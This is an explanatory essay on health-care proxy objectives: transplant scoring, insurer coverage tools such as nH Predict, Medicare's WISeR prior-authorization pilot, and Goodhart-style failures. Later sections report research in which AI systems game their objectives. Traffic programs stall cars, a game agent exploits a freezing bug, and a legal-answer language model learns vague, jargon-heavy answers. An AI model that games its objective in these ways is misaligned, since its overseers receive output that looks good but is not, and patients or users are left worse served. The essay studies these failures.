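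There is less evidence about what happened to British cancer patients than there is on age. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, found that the mix of diseases and ages among people receiving livers from brain-dead donors had changed significantly over time. The period included the pandemic, so the score may not be the only cause.

### What the transplant service changed

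NHS Blood and Transplant updated the survival estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed being in hospital as a factor in the models for patients without cancer, although statistical analysis had shown that it mattered. Neither change lengthened the five-year horizon. According to a committee paper from late 2025, the service's statisticians were still helping to make changes arising from a formal review, "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged". On 2 December 2026 the service also announced that children would get higher priority for adult donors' hearts after waiting five times longer than adults, as reported in The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

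The liver policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 keeps the score but limits where it applies. Livers from brain-dead adults go first to the most urgent patients and then to several other groups, including children with a rare liver cancer and some adults whose chronic liver disease has suddenly worsened. For each liver that reaches the main adult list, the program has a 90% chance of ranking patients by score and a 10% chance of offering the liver to patients with "variant syndromes", in order of waiting time. These are conditions, such as unbearable itching, that can justify a transplant without greatly shortening life in the near future. A formula based on survival would leave many of these patients near the bottom of the list, so the policy reserves them a share of livers based on their share of new patients.

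Only about 2,390 of the 6,623 liver transplants in the UK from March 2018 to September 2025 came from offers ranked by the score, not counting offers made during the first wave of the pandemic. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to transplant centres, which chose the patient. A centre can use one of these livers for a young patient or a cancer patient whom the score ranks low, though they carry about twice the risk of failure.

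The results so far are mixed. Before the scheme, 10–11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, depending on the year they joined. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The review covers at most two years after patients join the list and one year after a transplant, which is too short to show whether the scheme has added the years of life it was designed to add.

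## What happens when length of stay or savings guides coverage decisions?

A health insurer usually considers one patient at a time and checks whether the care meets its coverage rules, unlike a transplant service, which has to compare patients because a liver can go to only one of them. The insurer may do this before treatment, through prior authorization, during a stay in a nursing facility, or after treatment but before it pays the bill. Patients can still pay for care the insurer refuses to cover, but few can afford to for long.

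Software can influence coverage decisions without making them. It may forecast how long a patient will need care or flag doubtful requests, and the people who act on its output may have targets or fees that depend on how much care they refuse.

### How a 17-day average becomes a limit

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that replace traditional Medicare. The government pays such plans mostly a fixed amount per member, so shorter stays can save the insurer money. Since July 2019, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has reviewed the care members receive after leaving hospital. Its staff use a tool called nH Predict.

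According to UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much physical function they may regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital. It bases these forecasts on the experience of earlier patients. The forecasts are useful for planning discharges, since a coordinator who expects one in two weeks can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time.

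Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 35 days of care. A model that predicts the average, 17 days, for every patient is exactly right on average. But if the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of the patients lose coverage for a total of 31 days of care they need. Medicare's rule instead depends on each patient's needs. It covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there.

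A limit like this also shortens the stays on record. In the example, the average falls from 17 days to 13.9. If a developer retrained the model on the shortened stays and the insurer used the new average as its limit, the average would fall again, to 12.4, although patients' needs had not changed. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would not expose the problem, because the four patients who lost care would each have stayed exactly as long as predicted. Outsiders don't know whether nH Predict learns from stays it has influenced. UnitedHealth opposed the plaintiffs' requests for documents about nH Predict's design.

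### Within 1% of the forecast

The claim that the forecasts became limits comes mainly from a 2023 investigation of the tool by the news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average of a coordinator's cases, some stays could have run long, but only if shorter ones offset them. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the lawsuit that followed, citing STAT, alleges the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model.

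The *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

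UnitedHealth denies this. It says in its filing that naviHealth's care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only its physicians, currently about 122, can refuse it. According to the company, the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

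With that use, both accounts could be partly true. A patient with a short forecast may face an early review, and coverage can end at any review. Physicians could sign every refusal while a target influenced which cases reached them and when. STAT's reporting is evidence that a target existed, but not of how many patients left a facility before they were ready.

### A case about a promise

The federal court in Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can decide whether the company followed those documents without ruling on what Medicare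 should have covered. The plaintiffs could therefore win on both claims without establishing how often patients lost care they needed.

The plaintiffs have since won access to more evidence. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted their requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The most recent ruling, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs' opposing brief shows that the amendment concerned a filed-rate defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved.

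Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court extended one deadline at the September hearing, which may lead to further delays. Potter notes that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, and that Cigna is fighting one over a different system.

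### Ninety per cent of very few

In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often state the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials.

Suppose patients appealed 0.2% of 100,000 denials and won 90% of those appeals. That would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 denials never re-examined. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a persistent family, which would make 90% too high an estimate for denials in general. But very ill people may be both wrongly denied and unable to appeal.

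A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have since sent a missing record. An error rate for all decisions would also have to count approvals, including any that the insurer should have refused. The 90% also does not directly measure how accurately the tool forecasts numbers of days.

Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market are better supported. Potter cites nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, including 3.2 million denials. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. That works out to roughly 307,000 reversals, or about 10% of denials and 0.6% of all decisions. About 2.8 million denials were never appealed. Having independent doctors review a random sample of them would give a much better estimate of the true error rate than the appeals do.

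### A quarter of the spending avoided

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) then began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), one private company uses AI to help review requests. The pilot could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

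The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds and some knee surgery. Lists of them range from 13 broad services to 41 specific types. CMS describes them as typically elective, according to HFMA (2025), an association of healthcare finance managers. A doctor can skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

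CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the companies earn their money. For each request they refuse, the fee is

fee = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

where B is Medicare's average spending when patients in that area have the procedure, d is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and q is a quality multiplier between 90% and 100%. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews.

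If a company with top quality scores reviews a procedure with B = $4,000 and d = 5%, the fee is 0.25 × 4,000 × 0.95 = $950.

| Decision | Fee if the decision stands | Fee if the doctor gets it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0 | – |
| Refuse a procedure the patient does not need | $950 | $0 |
| Refuse a procedure the patient needs | $950 | $0 |

The formula doesn't account for whether the patient needed the procedure. It also doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead, or of later treatment if the patient gets worse. A wrong refusal earns the company the same fee as a correct one unless it is reversed, and a reversal only takes back the fee, leaving the company in the same position as if it had approved the request.

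If doctors get one in ten wrong refusals reversed, a wrong refusal still earns an average of 0.9 × $950 = $855. CMS would have to charge $8,550 for each reversal to bring that average down to zero, because 0.1 × $8,550 = $855. If half of wrong refusals were reversed, a penalty of $950 would be enough. CMS could also check a random sample of refusals and charge for the mistakes it found, which would not depend on whether anyone appealed.

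None of this proves that the companies refuse care to earn fees, but Medicare has some experience with the incentive. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, and the resulting denials produced a large backlog of appeals.

### The safeguards

The main safeguard officials cite is that a clinician must review any request before the company refuses it on medical grounds. This should catch crude software errors, although the clinician works for a company that earns more when it refuses requests. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can become exempt from review for a year or more.

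A formal appeal is harder because the doctor must first carry out the procedure, bill Medicare and have the claim denied, so someone risks having to pay for it. If the doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee. Companies can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, and they can earn the same fee as for a medical refusal if nobody successfully corrects the paperwork within 120 days.

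The quality multiplier is weak, because a company with the worst possible score loses only 10% of its fees. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom through careless refusals would still earn more if those refusals raised the number it could charge for by more than about 11%.

### January to June 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records of the pilot. In the first three months, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These counts are official, but they don't separate medical refusals from refusals for incomplete paperwork. They also date from 30 March, and doctors could resubmit first-quarter requests until late July, so the number of reversals could not be final before then, and appeals can take longer.

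The evidence of delay is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days. CMS told the Arizona company that the company had sent no decision letters, and questioned Virtix, in Washington, about its "denial patterns". The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

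In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. The records also contain doctors' complaints about patients crying in pain as they waited, but nobody has published a count of patients whose health suffered.

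Not every failure led to refusals. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

The best evidence on the amount of care comes from researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota, who compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Services outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. The data included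 patients without Medicare, so the fall among patients the pilot covered may have been larger.

The drop was greatest in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, so part of it probably reflects treatment that patients received later. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", and CMS could report a saving in either case.

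Congress has argued over the pilot but has not stopped it. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but that bill stalled. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against considering a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government runs out on 11 December.

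### Procedures that may not help

There is a good case for reviewing some of this care. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by doing more. Yaver (2026), who opposes the pilot, makes this point in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, a roughly fortyfold increase that growth in chronic wounds cannot explain.

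The evidence is stronger for keyhole surgery on arthritic knees. In a trial published in 2002, Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients with osteoarthritis of the knee to real surgery or to a sham operation with only skin cuts. Over two years, those who had real surgery reported no less pain and no better function than the others. A reviewer who refuses this operation spares the patient the risks of surgery and probably takes away nothing of value, so avoided spending is a reasonable proxy for good care in such cases.

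The evidence is less clear for spinal fractures. Some complaints in the CMS records concern patients waiting for a procedure that repairs a collapsed vertebra. Two trials in 2009 found that one form of it, an injection of bone cement, relieved pain no better than a sham procedure. A later trial found a benefit in patients with severe pain from fractures less than six weeks old, but another trial of recent fractures did not. If the benefit is real, an approval that takes four to eight weeks could come too late for the patients most likely to gain from it.

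The companies' fees would give them the same incentive to refuse a request even when delaying care was dangerous. So far, CMS has included mostly elective care. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF discussed adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

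## Why can a measure that tracks need still fail as an objective?

Cost, waiting time and length of stay are all somewhat related to what patients need, or hospitals would not have adopted them as objectives. But a proxy that roughly tracks most patients' needs can still do harm once a hospital ranks people by it or rewards staff for improving it.

A measure that tracks need can still fail as an objective in four ways. Its errors can follow a pattern, as when a cost-based score rated Black patients as healthier than they were because less was spent on their care. A programme that enrols only the highest-scoring patients, such as the top 3%, will also select some patients whose scores are high partly because of error. A service can put work the objective includes ahead of work it omits, as when an English eye service delayed follow-up appointments to meet a target for new ones. And people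 can change their behaviour to improve the number, as when schedulers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recorded the first free date as the one the veteran wanted.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that need and the proxy are on the same scale, and that

P = N + b + e

where P is the proxy, N is need, b is the average error for the patient's group, and e is random error that averages zero among patients with similar records. With enough past cases, a model trained to predict P will come close to

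E[P | X] = E[N | X] + E[b | X]

where X is everything the model has on record about a patient. The random error drops out because the model averages over many similar patients, but the group error stays. If b is 0 for one group and −2 for another, and the records reveal who belongs to which, a cut-off of 8 admits members of the first group at an expected need of 8 and members of the second at 10. More data would only help the model estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

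Removing group membership from the records helps only if nothing else in them is related to it. The model would then be wrong by the same amount for everyone, so the error would not change the ranking. In practice, past bills and home addresses are usually somewhat related to group membership.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says researchers may have neglected label errors because they often assume the errors are random. It gives arrest as an example of a label that differs from actual offending in a non-random way. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) use health care examples to show that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. They consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. A calibration check, for example, compares the predictions only with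 the proxy.

Some fairness corrections have the same weakness. One common method adjusts a model until its error rates are equal across groups, but those rates are inaccurate if the labels used to count errors are wrong. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* warns that this method can increase discrimination when the data contain measurement error.

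A measure can fail this way even if nobody cheats and no program searches hard for a high score. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital model that predicted length of stay. The plan was to maximise throughput by sending case managers to patients with short predicted stays, so that they went home sooner. But the model had learned that patients from less affluent zip codes tended to stay longer, so case managers would have gone disproportionately to better-off patients. The developers abandoned it before deployment. Its predictions may well have been correct, since a patient with no help at home can be slow to leave for reasons other than illness, but that patient may also be the one a case manager could help most.

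### Accurate labels for a different question

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe two steps in building a predictive tool. Developers first choose a recorded outcome, Y, to represent the outcome they care about, Y\*. They then train a model to predict Y. They can check the second step against past cases but not the first, because nobody has recorded Y\*. Developers who never think about the first step are implicitly assuming that Y and Y\* are the same.

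Guerdan and colleagues list five reasons why a label may differ from the outcome it stands for. The label may measure the wrong thing. Treatment may have changed the outcome. The records may show outcomes only for people who received a particular decision, and earlier decision-makers may have favoured some groups. An unrecorded factor may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. The last four reasons arise only when decisions affect outcomes, as they usually do in medicine.

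Even a perfect measure of one outcome may be an inadequate objective if decision-makers also care about other outcomes, a problem called omitted-payoff bias. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues discussed it in a 2018 study of American bail decisions. A model may predict better than judges which defendants will fail to appear in court, but judges may also be trying to prevent violent crime or treat racial groups fairly. Similarly, a triage model that predicted deterioration perfectly would not account for pain. The bias can also make people look worse at their jobs than they are. This may have happened to the doctors in the cost-score study, because the researchers judged their enrolment choices by a count of chronic conditions.

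Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, names the problem that made the patient with a severe allergic reaction look safe in the invented triage example. Target specification bias is the systematic difference between outcomes under the care patients actually received and outcomes under the conditions a doctor wants to know about, such as the same care for everyone.

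Tal's main example is a real case from 1995, when Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have given them low priority for admission.

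The death counts were accurate, so cleaner data would not have helped. Choosing a better label may not help either. A hospital can replace cost with a measure of illness, but it cannot collect records of how patients would have fared if doctors had ignored their asthma. It has to estimate those outcomes from the data it has, using assumptions about how doctors chose treatments. Tal concludes that a model's match with its labels overstates its accuracy for the people who use it.

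### Choosing the top 3%

Random error, which does no lasting harm when a model averages over many patients, matters again when a hospital selects individuals by a noisy score. Suppose that need and the score both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.7. Patients with high scores then tend to be ill, but some have high scores partly because of error. The average need of the selected patients, in standard deviations above the population mean, is

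average need = r × φ(t) / α

where r is the correlation, α is the share of patients selected, t is the cut-off and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve there. For the top 3%, t is 1.88 and φ(t) / α is 2.27. A perfect measure (r = 1) would therefore select patients whose need averaged 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.7, the figure is 1.59.

| Share selected | Average score | Average need | Difference |
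|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 |

Scores overstate need more as selection becomes stricter. Only about 35% of the patients in the top 3% by score would also be in the top 3% by need.

The exaggeration can also make a useless programme look effective. If the hospital scored the same patients again a year later, and their needs were unchanged but the random errors were new, their average score would fall from 2.27 to 1.11 (0.7² × 2.27). A manager who compared the two years might credit the programme with the whole drop.

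Still, selecting by this score is far better than selecting at random, and in the table average need keeps rising as selection gets stricter. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the true goal would, which is true almost by definition. The second is that maximising the proxy hard enough eventually makes things worse, which is true in some cases but not in this one.

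The result would be different if a few errors were enormous. Suppose typing mistakes send one record in a thousand to the top of the list, whatever the patient's health. A programme for the top 0.1% would then consist almost entirely of patients with mistyped records, who would be no sicker than average.

Stricter selection also magnifies the effect of a systematic error, even when the error itself stays the same size. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one group's scores are too low by half a standard deviation. A cut-off that admits half of the other group admits 31% of the underscored group. If the cut-off is raised so that it admits 3% of the other group, it admits only 0.9% of the underscored group. The underscored group's chance of qualifying therefore falls from about three fifths of the other group's to less than a third.

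### What the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a machine can drive everything its objective omits to the lowest possible level. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and increasing any of them uses limited resources. The person gives the machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that objective as far as resources allow.

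If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, and score higher.

Suppose a clinic provides new appointments (x) and follow-up care (y). Its resources limit it to x² + y² ≤ 100, neither amount can be negative, and the total value to patients is x + y. A manager tells the scheduler to maximise x.

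| New appointments | Follow-up care | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the objective helps, because the clinic was providing slightly too few new appointments. A manager who evaluated the scheduler early would have good reason to keep it. The last new appointments do the most harm, since going from 9 to 10 eliminates all the remaining follow-up care.

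In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's total value will fall below any chosen level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough and the problem meets a condition they call compactness. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

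In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the second theorem's conclusion is too weak and its condition too strong. The theorem does not show that a particular objective will do harm, because the floor may keep the outcome from being worse than the starting point. If the clinic had started with 4 units of each service, for a total of 8, even the worst row of the table would be an improvement. The condition also excludes any measure of value that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail when there is such a limit.

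Neth proposes a condition that is easier to apply. If an omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, then fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they started. The clinic that began with 8 units of follow-up care meets this condition, but the one that began with 4 doesn't. A manager could ask whether patients would be better off than now if follow-up care fell to its legal minimum and everything else went as well as possible. The results hold only in the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

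An objective that includes every attribute can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, an objective that agrees with human values in every state but one can still lead to catastrophe. In the paper's example, a machine controls two railway switches and has four options. Its objective scores three of them exactly as people would but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. With unlimited power to search, the machine picks the crash. The theorem shows that such an objective can exist, not that one is likely, and an error that made the crash look slightly less bad would have done no harm.

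In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in human workers. In their model, an employee who would do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for time, paying for the measured ones leads the employee to put less effort into the rest. In the extreme case, where an hour on either of two tasks is equally burdensome, any bonus for the measured task leads the employee to put all their effort into it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all, even if the other task can be measured perfectly.

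The harm occurs only when the tasks compete. If doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the first can improve both. This may partly explain why England's four-hour target seems to have saved lives, since moving one patient on frees a bed and a doctor for the next. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a recent proof by Wang and Huang that extends the idea to AI by showing that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must invest too little in any aspect of quality those measures omit.

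### When people work to the number

The clinic in the table did provide more new appointments, but often the number improves without any such increase. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart's law failure that help explain how. Regressional failure is the selection of error described above. Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values. The other two, causal and adversarial, cover most of what happens when people respond to a target.

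A causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for. English hospitals that reclassified trolleys as beds changed the recorded wait for a bed, but the patients stayed in the hallway. This can also happen in good faith. Pneumonia patients who got antibiotics within four hours were somewhat less likely to die, but prompt antibiotics may partly have been a sign of a well-run hospital. If so, a badly run hospital that hurried its antibiotics would not have gained the other advantages of a well-run one.

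An adversarial failure requires someone who knows what the measure is and has a different aim, like the VA managers who wanted to report short waits. Such failures are hard to predict from data collected before the measure became a target, because people had no reason to manipulate it then.

The classification fits systematic label error less well, because the cost score would have ranked patients wrongly on its first day, before anyone had responded to it and without any search for extreme values.

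### Simulated diabetes and a simulated epidemic

Researchers can study these failures in simulations, where they define both the objective they train a program on and the true objective they judge it by. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train programs of different sizes on nine flawed objectives, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes and a video game. In five of the nine cases, larger programs did worse on the true objective. In four of those the decline was sudden, so tests on smaller programs would have given little warning.

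The effect seemed to depend on the kind of flaw in the objective. The true score fell in one of the four cases where the objective had the right components but the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured something different or covered only part of the system. Nine cases that the researchers designed themselves cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that adjusting the weights in a scheduler's cost function matters less than finding out what it omits.

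In one traffic task, programs had to maximise average speed, although the true objective was a short journey for everyone. Small programs let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others a little. Larger programs stopped the car on the slip road indefinitely so that the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. English hospitals similarly kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department.

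The two health simulations are less clear-cut. In the epidemic simulation, a program tightened or loosened restrictions according to daily test results. Its objective balanced public health against the economy but omitted the political effects of restrictions. Larger programs imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the public might resent strict rules when few people seem to be ill, though a public health official might have called it a success.

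In the diabetes simulation, the program chose an insulin dose every five minutes. Its objective was to reduce the patient's health risk, while the true objective was to reduce the cost of insulin and emergency visits. Larger programs lowered the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulated disease but reversed the objectives, so the program tried to save money on insulin and the researchers judged it by the patient's health. Both teams reported a failure, which shows that the two objectives can conflict, but people still have to decide which one should count.

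### When a correlation breaks down

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true objective under some existing pattern of behaviour, such as current medical practice. They say reward hacking occurs when a program optimises such a proxy and gets a worse true result than the existing behaviour did. By this standard, a proxy has not failed merely because optimising it achieves less than it might have.

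The table gives the true scores in the two health simulations, where higher (less negative) is better.

| What the program followed | Diabetes (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing behaviour | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| The proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| The proxy, with the best penalty for reaching unfamiliar situations | −47.6 | −10.2 |
| The true objective | −43.4 | −2.7 |

In both cases the proxy correlated with the true objective under existing behaviour. Optimising the proxy led the program into situations that had been rare, where the correlation no longer held. Penalising unfamiliar situations prevented this and produced better results than existing behaviour. But the table shows the penalty strength that worked best. The researchers could identify it only because they knew the true objective, so a hospital would have to guess what strength to use.

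Penalising unusual doses, instead of unusual situations, did not improve on existing behaviour in either simulation. The diabetes program could give slightly less insulin each time, with no single dose far from normal, until the patient's blood sugar was well outside the healthy range.

The theory behind the penalty gives a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

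Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation under existing behaviour, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from it (the chi-squared divergence). Suppose r is 0.7 and the program raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true objective must improve by at least 0.41. If D is 4, the lower limit is −0.61, so the true objective might get worse.

This is a worst case. Treating the choice of the top 3% of patients as a departure from choosing at random gives a D of about 32 and a limit of −2.56. With normally distributed errors, the same choice produced a gain of 1.59. A hospital cannot work out which of these results to expect from the correlation alone, because the result depends on how the errors are distributed among the patients it selects.

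### Newer results

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a similar failure in objectives that give a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only once in 100 moves, an average of 1 point per move. If waiting at the intermediate step earns 5 points per move, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. A clinic that rewarded its scheduler for booking assessments as well as for completed treatment could have this problem if assessments were much quicker to arrange.

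*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions, using an objective based on surface features of its answers. The model's score rose, but its answers to 84 questions held back from training did not become more correct. They became longer, used more citations and jargon, and avoided reaching a conclusion. The paper proves that never committing to an answer is the best policy under any such objective that does not penalise evasion. This was a small experiment outside medicine, but the objective for a triage chatbot could have the same flaw. A chatbot rewarded for careful wording and never penalised for vagueness could score well by telling everyone to consider seeing a doctor.

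The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common sequence. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Later, the model starts to produce unusual outputs that the scoring method can't judge reliably, and superficial features account for most of the score. This resembles the clinic whose first extra appointments helped patients.

Other researchers are looking for remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty objective, and its tests include the diabetes and epidemic simulations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains programs against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

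### From a simulation to a clinic's scheduler

A typical clinic scheduler has much less freedom than the programs in these experiments. It can move appointments and double-book slots, but it cannot close the clinic or keep a patient waiting indefinitely. Staff can overrule it, and patients complain, so it is less likely to find a strategy as extreme as stopping a car on a slip road. The theorems about omitted attributes also assume that optimisation continues to the end, which no clinic would knowingly allow.

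Schedulers that learn by trial and error are closer to the programs in the experiments. Such a scheduler may need a million trial decisions, and a clinic with 1,400 booking requests a fortnight would take about 27 years to supply them. Developers therefore train it in a simulated clinic, where it can exploit the simulation's mistakes as well as gaps in its objective. Some of Pan and colleagues' game-playing programs found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, and scored well by never flying. A scheduler trained in a simulated clinic where patients never give up after a long wait would learn that long waits don't reduce attendance.

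In other respects the simulations are too optimistic. The researchers knew the true objective and could see when it began to fall. A clinic that doesn't measure need would see only that the proxy was rising. The simulated patients also did not learn to exploit the system, and no manager's job depended on the score.

Patterned error and the selection of error arise whenever someone ranks patients by a faulty score, even on paper, so they don't depend on these experiments. How far the findings about omitted attributes apply depends on how hard the clinic optimizes for its target, which is only partly determined by the software. If managers adjust a simple scheduler every month and keep whichever settings raise slot use, after several years they will have carried out a long search for high slot use, even though the program never learned anything.

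## How can an objective be specified and checked before it does harm?

The hospital with the biased cost score already held its patients' diagnoses and blood tests, and the English eye service could have counted the follow-up appointments it was postponing. Both could have checked this information to see whom their objective left out, but nobody did so in time. The check takes several steps, and their order matters because a hospital must decide what a tool is for before it can choose a label or an audit for it.

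### Writing down the decision

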